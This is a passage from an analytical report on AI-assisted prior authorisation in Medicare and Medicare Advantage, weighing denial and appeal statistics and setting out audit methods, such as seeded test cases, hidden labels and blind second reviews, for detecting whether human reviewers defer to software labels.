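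The documents are weaker still as evidence of how often something happened. In response to investigators' requests, the companies chose which documents to hand over, and Senate staff, who were arguing a case, chose which of those to quote. One document is enough to show that UnitedHealthcare knew its technology could increase denials, but even many documents selected this way would not show what share of its denials resulted from automation bias.

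An internal document can also support two very different interpretations. In December 2022, a group at UnitedHealthcare discussed using machine learning to identify post-acute cases that might lead to an appeal. One member described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process" so that there would be no appeal to lose. This could mean preventing wrongful denials. The Senate subcommittee suspects that the company was mainly interested in patients who were likely to appeal. If so, fewer denials would be overturned, but patients who never appeal would be no better off.

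The lawsuits have tested very little of this so far. A judge can let a claim proceed because the allegations would matter if true, or dismiss it because Medicare law overrides it, without deciding whether the events took place. The companies' denials deserve the same caution. UnitedHealth's description of nH Predict relies on statements by people who work for the business, which the plaintiffs have yet to challenge at trial.

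Missing documents are also difficult to interpret. The Senate subcommittee argues that insurers put pressure on staff informally, in ways "unlikely to be captured in computer code or official communication". That is plausible, so written policies that show no such pressure don't prove that reviewers were free to disagree. But an accusation that no document could disprove needs other support, such as testimony from many employees or a pattern in their decisions.

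Recent requests for information address influence more directly. In July 2026, prompted partly by new inspector general reports on denials, two members of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare what policies it had adopted since October 2025 to stop predictive technologies from "unduly influencing the work of human clinicians". Such policies would show what the company wants its reviewers to do, but to learn what reviewers actually do, investigators would need the dates of nH Predict's projections and of the coverage reviews, a record of who saw each projection, and the decision that followed. If UnitedHealth keeps such records, the lawsuit could make them public, though a settlement might prevent that.

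## What denial, appeal and survey figures can show

Outsiders can count the denials and appeals that insurers report, but they can't watch the reviewers at work. The counts therefore show what happened to requests but rarely why it happened. They cover far more patients than any experiment, and much of the public argument about AI and insurance depends on them.

### UnitedHealthcare's rising denial rate

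UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to the Senate subcommittee's 2024 report. Between those years, its parent company bought naviHealth, and a company committee tentatively approved its sorting model. Many people linked the rise in denials to these events. In *Senate report slams Medicare Advantage insurers for using predictive technology*, Vogel (2024) summarised the report as alleging that insurers had used algorithmic tools to increase denials sharply.

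The overall denial rate for post-acute care can rise without any reviewer becoming stricter if a larger share of requests is for the types of care that insurers deny more often. In June 2024, UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities and 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide more intensive therapy. At those rates, an insurer would deny 18% of requests overall if it received nine skilled nursing requests for every rehabilitation request, and 24% if it received four.

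But a change in the mix can't explain the whole rise. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations write that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing alone more than doubled in the two years after the purchase of naviHealth. Something about the reviews probably changed too. But naviHealth brought its own staff, managers and procedures as well as its software, and the denial rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

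The senators also argue that the problem has since "intensified", partly because the skilled nursing denial rate rose from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024. This is weak evidence because it compares a full year with one month. UnitedHealth received 41,486 skilled nursing requests that month, so the difference amounts to about 125 denials. It would be more accurate to say that the rate had stopped rising quickly but had not fallen.

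Future trends will be even harder to interpret, because insurers are cutting back on prior authorisation. Suppose an insurer denies 100 of 1,000 requests, then stops requiring approval for 300 that it always approved. Its denial rate rises from 10% to about 14%, although it still denies the same 100 requests.

### The inspector general's reports

The senators were responding to two reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published in June 2026. Both cover requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers processed in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* deals with skilled nursing, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* deals with two kinds of facility that cost more. The costs in the table are 2023 averages for traditional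 Medicare, from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

| Type of facility | Average cost of a stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | about a third | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | about a third | 36% |

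The 99.7% figure that many news stories quoted is UnitedHealth's overturn rate for skilled nursing appeals. The company received 42% of these appeals, or roughly 1,030, and upheld only about three of its denials. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth largely drove the high overall rate, but the other 18 insurers still reversed about 91% of their appealed denials.

Rates this high suggest that something was wrong with the first review. Careful physicians can disagree about borderline requests, as when Humana's reviewers split four to three over the same patient. If one of the four who voted for denial had decided that case alone, a random colleague from the other six would have reversed the decision half the time. Such disagreement might therefore produce an overturn rate of about 50%, but it could hardly produce one of 95%.

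The first reviewers may have read too little, though other explanations are possible. Even if they did, we still wouldn't know whether a label or a sorted queue was the reason.

### What a high overturn rate leaves open

Most patients never appeal. The skilled nursing percentages come from about 13,500 denials, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals, according to *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026). Nobody knows how many of the roughly 11,000 denials that were not appealed were wrong, and the total number of wrongful denials depends almost entirely on them. The table below counts every reversal as a wrongful denial.

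| If the denials that nobody appealed were | Wrongful denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2,313 | 17% |
| Wrong 13% of the time | about 3,750 | 28% |
| Wrong as often as the appealed ones | about 12,800 | 95% |

The 13% in the middle row is the share of prior authorisation denials that experts judged to be errors in an earlier HHS OIG study (American Physical Therapy Association [APTA], 2022). The experts reviewed a set of denials instead of relying on appeals. The study covered many kinds of care, so the true figure for skilled nursing could be quite different.

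An overturn rate can be misleading by itself. In 2021, Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. This means about 9% of all denials were overturned on appeal. An insurer could lose four in five appeals even if most of its denials were correct, provided that the people who appealed mainly had good cases.

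I'd expect patients with strong cases to appeal more often, but the tendency may be weak here.

Patients waiting for a skilled nursing bed are usually in hospital and often frail. The Medicare Rights Center reports that those who appealed waited around six days for an answer. Some people with a good case will give up or go home.

New evidence can also arrive with the appeal. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from doctors. In the MRI example, suppose the doctor's office sent page 31 only with the appeal. The first reviewer would have decided correctly on the evidence available, and the reversal wouldn't show how carefully anyone had read the file. If page 31 had been there from the start, the reversal would show that the first reviewer missed or discounted it, though perhaps because of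 a quota rather than a label. HHS OIG's data don't distinguish these cases, and its investigators acknowledged that they couldn't tell which denials were inappropriate.

A low overturn rate doesn't show that the first review was good. CVS denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals and reversed only 10% of those denials on appeal. Its first reviewers may have been unusually accurate, or its appeal reviewers may have applied the same overly strict reading of the rules. Automation bias could even lower the overturn rate, because a physician who sees the same "likely not met" label on appeal and gives it too much weight will uphold the denial.

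The link to software is weaker still. naviHealth processed half of the skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Commentators have tied these figures to nH Predict, but UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using it for prior authorisation in May 2023, 13 months before the period HHS OIG studied. If that is true, nH Predict can't have influenced these decisions, although other software might have.

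The denial figures have several possible explanations that don't involve software. For-profit plans generally denied more requests than non-profit ones, which led HHS OIG to suggest that financial incentives may be partly responsible. Insurers also denied 40% of skilled nursing requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. A company policy, a misreading of Medicare's rules or a model's score could each produce this gap.

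### How Medicare's AI pilot works

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. Doctors either ask a private technology company for approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays them.

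The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, requires a human clinician to review every denial, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Fu reports in *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* that Virtix Health, which handles requests in Washington, told the Seattle Times that it uses AI only to approve requests and that a board-certified physician takes part in every denial. The clinicians therefore work from a pre-sorted queue.

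What clinicians should infer from that queue depends on the share of all requests that meet the criteria, which CMS hasn't published. The chief executive of Humata Health, the company for Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. If that is accurate and the software never approves a request it shouldn't, then when 900 of 1,000 requests meet the criteria, clinicians see 108 that meet them and 100 that don't. When only 500 do, clinicians see 60 that meet them and 500 that don't. A clinician who assumes that a request in the queue fails the criteria would be wrong about half the time in the first case and usually right in the second.

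### Paying companies for what Medicare doesn't spend

The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a service. The digital rights group EFF puts that share at up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

CMS argues that other rules remove companies' incentive to deny too much. A company earns nothing from a denial that a patient or doctor successfully appeals. It is paid only once per patient and must process unlimited resubmissions at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions, lowers payments to companies with poor quality scores, and can remove a company that makes too many mistakes.

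Records that EFF obtained by suing CMS suggest that the quality scores are a weak deterrent, because a low score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. A company facing the full 10% cut would still earn more if the practices that lowered its score increased the denials it is paid for by more than about 11%, since 1.11 times 0.9 is roughly 1. This estimate leaves out the cost of reviewing requests and the risk of losing the contract, which may matter more than the score.

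None of this shows that a clinician has relied too heavily on software. The payment rule puts pressure on the company, which could pass that pressure on to its clinicians through quotas, performance reviews or screen design, or shield them from it. EFF points out that the public still knows little about the AI systems involved.

### More than 20,000 denials in three months

According to EFF's records, two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more requests than it approved. Virtix's denial rate was far higher than that of Medicare Advantage plans, which usually deny about 7% of requests.

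The comparison isn't fair, though. CMS chose these services because it suspected widespread waste. KFF Health News reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, for example, had risen by nearly 700% in two years. Doctors were also new to the process, and Virtix says some requests lacked the necessary documents. If the figures count each resubmission separately, one patient could account for several denials.

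Low denial rates would be just as hard to interpret. Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was fully working. A low denial rate in Ohio during that period would reflect unfinished software rather than careful or lenient reviewers.

The mix of requests has since changed as well. According to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* page, providers with an approval rate of at least 80% learned in June that they were exempt from review. Suppose these providers had sent 400 of every 1,000 requests and 10% of theirs were denied, compared with 50% of everyone else's. Exempting them would raise the overall denial rate from 34% to 50% without any change in how clinicians decided.

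Individual denials are more revealing than the totals. An Arizona doctor told KFF Health News that a request for a neck injection was denied on the grounds that the patient wasn't eligible for a mid-back procedure. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial listed numbness as a reason. The doctors suspect that AI garbled the records. Humata's chief executive said he hadn't heard of any such errors.

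If software introduced these mistakes, the clinicians apparently approved the denials without checking them against the file, which would be an error of commission. But a tired person can also misread "no numbness", and two anecdotes can't show how common either kind of mistake is. CMS could find out by comparing what the software extracted from each file with the original.

In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, respondents reported denials that often conflicted with clinical criteria and lacked a clear explanation, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and the hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, so these reports are a reason to examine the files but can't replace that examination.

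### The dispute over the pilot

CMS says WISeR applies Medicare's existing coverage rules, protects patients from unnecessary procedures that could harm them, and should eventually approve most requests quickly. This is a reasonable case for reviewing some services in advance, regardless of how clinicians respond to the software. Evidence that clinicians deferred to the software would still be a reason to change the review process, even if the pilot saved money.

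Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems including backlogs and missing decision letters. Its letter to Virtix mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care. Companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed launch.

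In July the Senate voted along party lines against an attempt to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, so Congress could reconsider the pilot soon.

### What physicians believe about insurers' AI

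In the American Medical Association's 2025 survey, 61% of physicians worried that AI would worsen denials, according to Undark. People sometimes cite this figure as evidence that AI is already worsening them.

The physicians in the survey see insurers' decisions, but they can't see whether a reviewer had a pre-score, opened the file or would have decided differently without the score. When a physician's denials increase, the change is real, but tighter criteria or stricter reviewers could also have caused it. Much of the physicians' worry is also about the future.

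The survey is still useful as evidence of distrust, which can affect the figures. Physicians who think a machine refused their patient may appeal more often, or decide that appealing is pointless. A survey of the nurses and physicians who work for insurers would give more direct evidence of how labels affect decisions, because they know whether they see a label and whether anyone penalises them for disagreeing with it, though they might not notice how much it had influenced them.

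### The missing comparison

MACPAC found in June 2026 that no study had compared denials with and without automation, but people still cite figures that seem to make the comparison. For example, the Senate subcommittee found that Humana's denial rate for post-acute care was 16 times higher than its denial rate for all requests. A popular claim misreports this as denial rates being 16 times higher when insurers used AI. Both of Humana's rates could include some decisions made with software and others made without it, and insurers have an obvious reason to look harder at a $43,000 hospital stay than at a routine test.

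WISeR is unlikely to fill the gap as it stands. CMS chose the six states partly because it could compare them with others, but in the other states most of these services need no prior authorisation. The comparison could therefore show what happens when Medicare introduces AI-supported review where there was almost no advance review before, but not what the AI adds. To measure that, CMS would need some clinicians to review a random sample of requests without the software's sorting or output, and independent physicians to check the decisions made with and without it.

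HHS OIG plans to examine a sample of post-acute care case files in depth. If its reviewers see only what was in each file at the time of the first decision, they could separate wrongful denials from those due to missing paperwork, which the appeal figures can't do. They could also record whether software had scored or summarised the case and what the first reviewer saw on screen. HHS OIG has also urged CMS to collect data on every request, including the type of service and the contractor. Adding a field for the software's output would take little work and would let researchers see whether wrongful denials are more common where the software was wrong.

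## How to detect deference in a working queue

If insurers stored the software's output alongside each decision, the easiest figure to calculate would be the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers don't follow. But it can make reviewers look more or less careful than they are.

### Why the override rate isn't enough

In the earlier example, 80 of the 240 requests labelled "likely not met" actually qualify. One reviewer reads every file and decides correctly 90% of the time, whatever the label. Another accepts 60% of the labels without opening the file and reads the rest just as carefully.

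| Reviewer | Labels that are right | Labels overridden | Patients wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file | 67% | 37% | 8 |
| Accepts 60% of labels unread | 67% | 15% | 51 |
| Reads every file | 95% | 14% | 1 |

The careful reviewer denies 144 of the 160 requests that fail the criteria and 8 of the 80 that qualify, so agrees with 63% of the labels. The other reviewer agrees with 85%. In this comparison, the override rate correctly identifies the reviewer who defers, because that reviewer has the lower rate. But in the last row the software has improved, and the careful reviewer agrees with 86% of its labels. Someone who looked only at override rates would wrongly conclude that the careful reviewer was the one skipping files.

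Setting a target override rate would not help either. A reviewer who overrode 88 of the original 240 labels at random would match the careful reviewer's rate but still wrongly deny about 51 patients.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI advice and point out that how often people agree with a machine, or switch to its answer, doesn't show whether they were right to. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

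To interpret an override rate, an insurer needs to know the right answers, or what the reviewer would have decided without the label. It can find out in several ways.

### Planting cases with known answers

A seeded case is a test case, with a known right answer, that the insurer places unannounced in a live queue. The insurer takes an old file, changes the identifying details, and has independent physicians confirm that the request meets the criteria. It then attaches the label "likely not met" and sends the file to a reviewer with the day's ordinary work. The system intercepts the decision before it triggers a letter or enters the official statistics.

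Of 20 wrongly labelled test cases, the careful reviewer would deny about 2 and the deferring one about 13. If the insurer investigated everyone who denied 6 or more, it would wrongly suspect the careful reviewer about 1% of the time and miss the deferring one less than once in 1,000 tests. Milder deference is harder to detect. A reviewer who accepted 20% of labels without checking them would deny 5 or 6 of the 20 on average, so the same rule would miss that reviewer about half the time.

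A reviewer could also deny 13 of the 20 because they don't understand the criteria. To rule this out, the insurer can make two versions of each test case, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did in their breast imaging experiment. Half the reviewers get a test case with the wrong label, and the other half get the same case with no label. If both halves deny it equally often, the label isn't causing the denials.

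The insurer also needs test cases with correct labels. Otherwise a reviewer who approved everything would get a perfect score.

Airports have long tested their staff this way. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reports that the US aviation regulator planned to collect the results every three months to judge security teams.

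Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who spotted more of the projected items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

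Each screener had to see about 100 images before the scores reached the minimum reliability for rough comparisons, and about 200 before they reached the level recommended when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. The insurer in the example could use only 20 because it was looking for a difference as large as 2 wrongful denials versus 13. To rank its reviewers or discipline one, it would probably need numbers closer to the airport's. A reviewer who closes 60 requests a day handles about 7,200 in six months, so 100 test cases would be 1.4% of the work and take about 13 hours at eight minutes each. For comparison, the airport projected images onto 2.9% of bags.

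The airport's experience also shows how such tests can mislead. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, perhaps because they had improved or had started to recognise the images, and the high scores made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. An earlier study had found that about a third of the images at one airport looked artificial. Screeners also caught fewer real items in covert tests than projected ones, so the scores overstated how well they detected real items. The airport had no usable data on false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would have received a perfect score.

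Insurance reviewers could learn to recognise test cases too, for example from a familiar file or a doctor's office that never answers the phone, and could warn their colleagues. The insurer could cheat by planting only easy cases. Using fresh cases chosen by someone outside the review department would make it harder for reviewers to spot the tests and for the insurer to rig them.

### Hiding the label from some requests

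An insurer can measure a label's influence on reviewers, without knowing which decisions were right, by hiding the label on a random few requests. The software still scores every request and stores the result. Analysts then compare denial rates between requests where the reviewer saw the label and requests with the same stored label where it was hidden. Grimon and Mills did this for households in the Colorado child protection trial, where staff knew that they would sometimes have no score.

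If the deferring reviewer reads every file that has no label, they would deny 85% of the flagged requests with the label showing and 63% with it hidden. About 60 requests in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap that large, but detecting a gap of three percentage points would take about 4,000 in each.

The comparison shows that the label changed decisions, but independent physicians would have to check a sample from both groups to determine whether the label made decisions worse. Along with the label, the insurer must hide anything that repeats it, such as an AI-written summary or a nurse's recommendation based on it.

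Reviewers can notice that a label is missing and take extra care, which would make the label seem more influential than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions*, a paper on trials of this kind, models how an experiment's design can bias the people making the decisions. If the screen normally shows nothing for unflagged requests, a reviewer who sees no label may instead think the software found nothing wrong. A message such as "score not available" prevents that misunderstanding but tells the reviewer that the request is part of a test.

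People's response to a label can also change as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice had addressed this. The invented results below, from a year into a trial, show why it matters.

| Reviewers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never seen the label | 90% |
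| Are seeing it for the first time | 93% |
| Have seen it all year | 88% |
| Saw it all year and have just lost it | 85% |

The label immediately improves reviewers' performance by 3 points, which is all a short trial would detect. As reviewers get used to the label, their performance falls by 5 points, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect, so overall they do 2 points worse than without it. Reviewers who lose the label after a year do 5 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that they have lost some skill.

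If reviewers' habits depend on how often they see a label, hiding it on a random half of requests would give a misleading answer, because every reviewer would develop roughly half the habit. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead. Some always see the label, some never do, and others gain or lose it on staggered dates. With monthly changes over six months, this design needs at least 12 reviewers, and many more for a precise answer.

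Hiding only 2% of labels is a less disruptive compromise. It leaves reviewers' habits almost intact, so it shows how the label affects them now, but not how they would decide if they had never seen labels.

### Showing one of two equally good scores

An organisation can randomly choose which of two scores to show instead of hiding a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tried this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one model's score for each applicant and didn't know which model had produced it.

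When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions barely depended on which score they saw. But the data are still compatible with an increase of up to about 1.1 points, more than a quarter of the 4% admission rate when officers saw the lower score.

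This design suits decisions with no agreed right answer, because it tests only whether a different score would have changed the decision. An insurer could use it for requests that one model labels "likely not met" and an equally accurate model doesn't. It wouldn't show whether having a score at all makes reviewers read less, since they all see one.

### Having someone decide again without the label

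In a blind second review, another clinician decides the same request from the same file without seeing the label, the summary or the first decision. The insurer should choose requests at random, including approvals, because a sample of denials alone would miss wrongful approvals.

Some disagreement is normal. If two careful reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 18% of requests. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. The table shows what happens when a careful reviewer reconsiders the 240 flagged requests.

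| First reviewer | Denied first, approved second | Approved first, denied second |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every file | 22 | 22 |
| Accepts 60% of labels unread | 61 | 9 |

When the first reviewer defers to the label, most disagreements are requests that the first reviewer denied and the second approved, because the label pushes only the first reviewer towards denial. A first reviewer who was stricter than the second would produce the same pattern. The insurer can check for this by repeating the comparison on requests that had no label.

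A blind review doesn't interfere with the original decision, and the insurer can reverse any wrongful denial it finds. The review mainly requires clinicians' time, 48 hours for 240 files at 12 minutes each. An insurer could get a flattering result by choosing unusually strict second reviewers or by giving them only the pages that the software had selected. In the MRI example, two physicians who both receive a file without page 31 will agree on the wrong decision.

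### Comparing requests on either side of a cut-off

If the software attaches a label to every request above a cutoff score, an auditor can compare requests just above the cutoff with those just below it, as Albright did with bail recommendations in Kentucky. Suppose reviewers deny 42% of 500 requests just above the cutoff and 30% of 500 just below it. Requests in the two groups are almost equally likely to fail the criteria, so most of the 12-point gap probably comes from the label.

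The auditor must first check that nothing else changes at the line. If labelled requests also go to a different team or have a shorter time limit, the gap includes those effects too. The auditor should also look for an unusually large number of requests just to one side of the line, which could mean staff are adjusting the information they enter to get the result they want.

This comparison needs no experiment, so a regulator could run it on old records. It applies only to requests near the cut-off, but those are often close calls, where a label is most likely to change the decision. An insurer could obstruct the audit by moving the cut-off often, or by keeping the labels and deleting the scores.

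When a cut-off decides which requests a person reviews, comparing requests just above and below it can show how many patients lose coverage because a person reviewed their request, but it can't isolate a label's effect. For example, reviewers might deny 8% of the requests that narrowly missed automatic approval, while almost identical requests were approved automatically. Physicians would then need to check whether those denials were correct.

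### Recording a judgement before and after the label

Another approach is to ask the reviewer for a decision, show the label, and then let them change it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure like this.

Imagine that the careful reviewer does this for the 240 flagged requests. In 152 of them, the first decision matches the label. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, such cases can't show whether anyone relied on the machine. In 16 of the other 88, the reviewer was wrong and the label was right, and in the remaining 72 the reviewer was right and the label was wrong. Suppose the reviewer corrects 12 of the 16 mistakes after seeing the label, but also abandons 18 of the 72 correct decisions. The standard measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses, work out as follows.

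| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | Mistakes corrected ÷ all first decisions that were wrong when the advice was right | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions kept ÷ all first decisions that were right when the advice was wrong | 54 ÷ 72 = 75% |

Reliance on incorrect advice is whatever remains of the second measure, here 25%.

The reviewer made 24 mistakes before seeing the labels and 30 afterwards. The two scores of 75% don't show this increase because they have different denominators, so an audit should report the counts as well.

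Adding the two percentages helps show whether a reviewer can tell good labels from bad. Anyone who can't will average a total of 100%, however often they switch. Someone who switched to the label in a random third of disagreements, for instance, would score 33% on the first measure and 67% on the second. The reviewer in the earlier example scores 150%, so they have some ability to tell which labels to follow. Guo and colleagues measure the same ability against an ideal decision-maker who follows the machine just as often.

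When reviewers give a number instead of a yes or no, the usual measure is the weight of advice.

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The physician in an earlier example who moved from 70% to 45% after seeing a score of 20% gave the score a weight of 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, though one study of family doctors using an AI's cancer risk estimates found 0.54. The weight can't be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate. Researchers often trim values below 0 or above 1, which can hide people who move away from the advice or past it.

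Recording a reviewer's decision before the label appears has a serious weakness as a test for deference, because it changes the behaviour the insurer wants to measure. A reviewer who normally accepts 60% of labels without reading the file can't do that when no label is showing, and might look as good as a careful one. The method measures how much a label changes the decisions of people who have already considered the file. Reviewers can also game it by entering the label they expect the software to give. Some people change their minds on any second look, so a comparison group should get a second look with no label.

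### Telling unread files from reluctance to disagree

Reviewers may fail to correct the software's mistakes because they don't notice them, or because they notice but hesitate to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating these two causes with signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells wrong labels from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before overriding a label.

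Both can be calculated from seeded cases. H is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer overrides, and F is the share of right labels that they override. The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.3.

Sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The table adds a third reviewer, who reads every file but overrides a label only when the evidence is overwhelming.

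| Reviewer | Wrong labels overridden (H) | Right labels overridden (F) | Agreement with the 240 labels | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file | 90% | 10% | 63% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Accepts 60% of labels unread | 36% | 4% | 85% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Reads every file but hesitates to override | 59% | 1% | 80% | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The last two reviewers have similar agreement rates, but one isn't looking at the evidence. The other sees it but doesn't act on it, perhaps because supervisors question every override.

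Low sensitivity isn't always the reviewer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed screens and too little time among the things that stop people noticing a problem, along with gaps in attention, motivation and training. The figures are also unstable for one person with 20 test cases, and someone who overrides every wrong label gets an infinite score, so calculating them for groups of reviewers is safer.

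### What time and document logs can show

Most review systems could log how long a file was open and which documents the reviewer looked at. These logs cost little, cover every request and can reveal extreme cases, such as the average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's physicians reportedly spent on each PxDx claim. They can also show when a physician never opened the therapy notes and so couldn't have weighed what they contain.

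Review times above that minimum are hard to interpret, because a review can be short when the request is easy, when a highlight helps, or when the reviewer defers to the label. Comparing logs from reviews with the label hidden and with it showing removes some of this ambiguity. If reviewers open five documents when the label is hidden but two on similar requests when it is showing, the label is reducing how much they read.

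Logs are also the easiest measure to game. If an insurer requires at least eight minutes per file, a reviewer can open the file, answer emails for seven minutes and then accept the label. If it requires reviewers to open every document, they can click through them without reading. Some reviewers may slow down in good faith and still learn nothing, because they reread the summary or look only for evidence that supports the label.

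The insurer can test whether the extra time helps by checking whether reviewers now catch more of the wrong labels in seeded cases. It can also put the deciding fact on a particular page, such as the note about the weak leg on page 31, and check whether the reviewer opened that page and what they decided. A reviewer who never opened it has a different problem from one who opened it and still denied the scan. Review time alone is better for choosing which files to check than for scoring reviewers.

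### When physicians disagree about the right answer

Seeded cases need a right answer, but physicians often disagree about medical necessity. Langer, Baum and Schlicker face a similar problem with unfair outputs and conclude that people have to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well they detect violations.

For coverage decisions, three physicians could separately judge each potential test case against the plan's written criteria without seeing the label, and the insurer could use only the cases on which all three agreed.

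A test that uses only clear cases can miss deference, because a reviewer could do well on it and still follow the label whenever a case was close. For disputed requests, the insurer can measure the label's influence without deciding which answer is right. If 50% of its reviewers deny a request when they see no label and 80% deny it when they see one, the label changes the decision for about 30% of them. The insurer may accept that if the label reflects a considered policy, but it can't claim that the reviewers decided independently.

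### Whether the tests are fair to patients and reviewers

A hidden label might have helped the reviewer reach the right decision. In the earlier example, ideal use of the label reduced mistakes from 112 to 67 in every 1,000 requests. Hiding it for a random 2% of requests would therefore cause about one extra mistake per 1,000, and fewer if reviewers didn't use it ideally. The insurer can prevent some of these mistakes by having a second clinician check each denial in the hidden group before the letter goes out.

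Showing the label isn't necessarily safer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a risk assessment's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Insurers that say their clinicians already decide independently also have little reason to object to hiding the label, because if that is true, hiding it won't change the clinicians' decisions.

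Deliberately showing reviewers a less favourable score for a real patient is much harder to justify. Lee and colleagues considered it impermissible to do the same to college applicants, so they used two models of similar quality. For the same reason, an insurer should attach false labels only to invented or retired files.

Seeded cases take reviewers' time away from real patients and involve some deception. The insurer can tell staff that test cases exist without saying which ones they are. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew the airport was monitoring them this way. Knowing about the tests may make people more alert. If so, the results describe reviewers who know they might be tested, and the insurer would have to keep testing for the results to stay valid.

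### A minimal audit

Seeded cases catch reviewers who follow wrong labels but miss the labels' influence on borderline requests. Hiding labels can reveal that influence, but not whether it does harm. A modest combination of methods would cover most of these gaps. The figures below are for an insurer with 50 reviewers over six months.

| Part of the audit | Amount | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|
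| Prepare test cases | 120 files, each judged by three physicians | 72 hours |
| Seed them in the queue | 40 per reviewer: 20 with a wrong label, 10 with a right one, 10 with none | 267 hours |
| Repeat reviews blind | 400 random requests, including approvals | 80 hours |
| Hide labels at random | 2% of requests | Little, apart from checking denials |
| Compare requests near each cut-off | All stored records | None |

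The hours total about 420, less than 1% of the 48,000 that 50 full-time reviewers work in six months. At 60 requests a day each, the reviewers would handle 360,000 requests in that time, so hiding 2% of labels would affect 7,200 requests. If about a quarter of those were flagged, as in the earlier example, the insurer could detect a difference of three or four percentage points in the denial rate.

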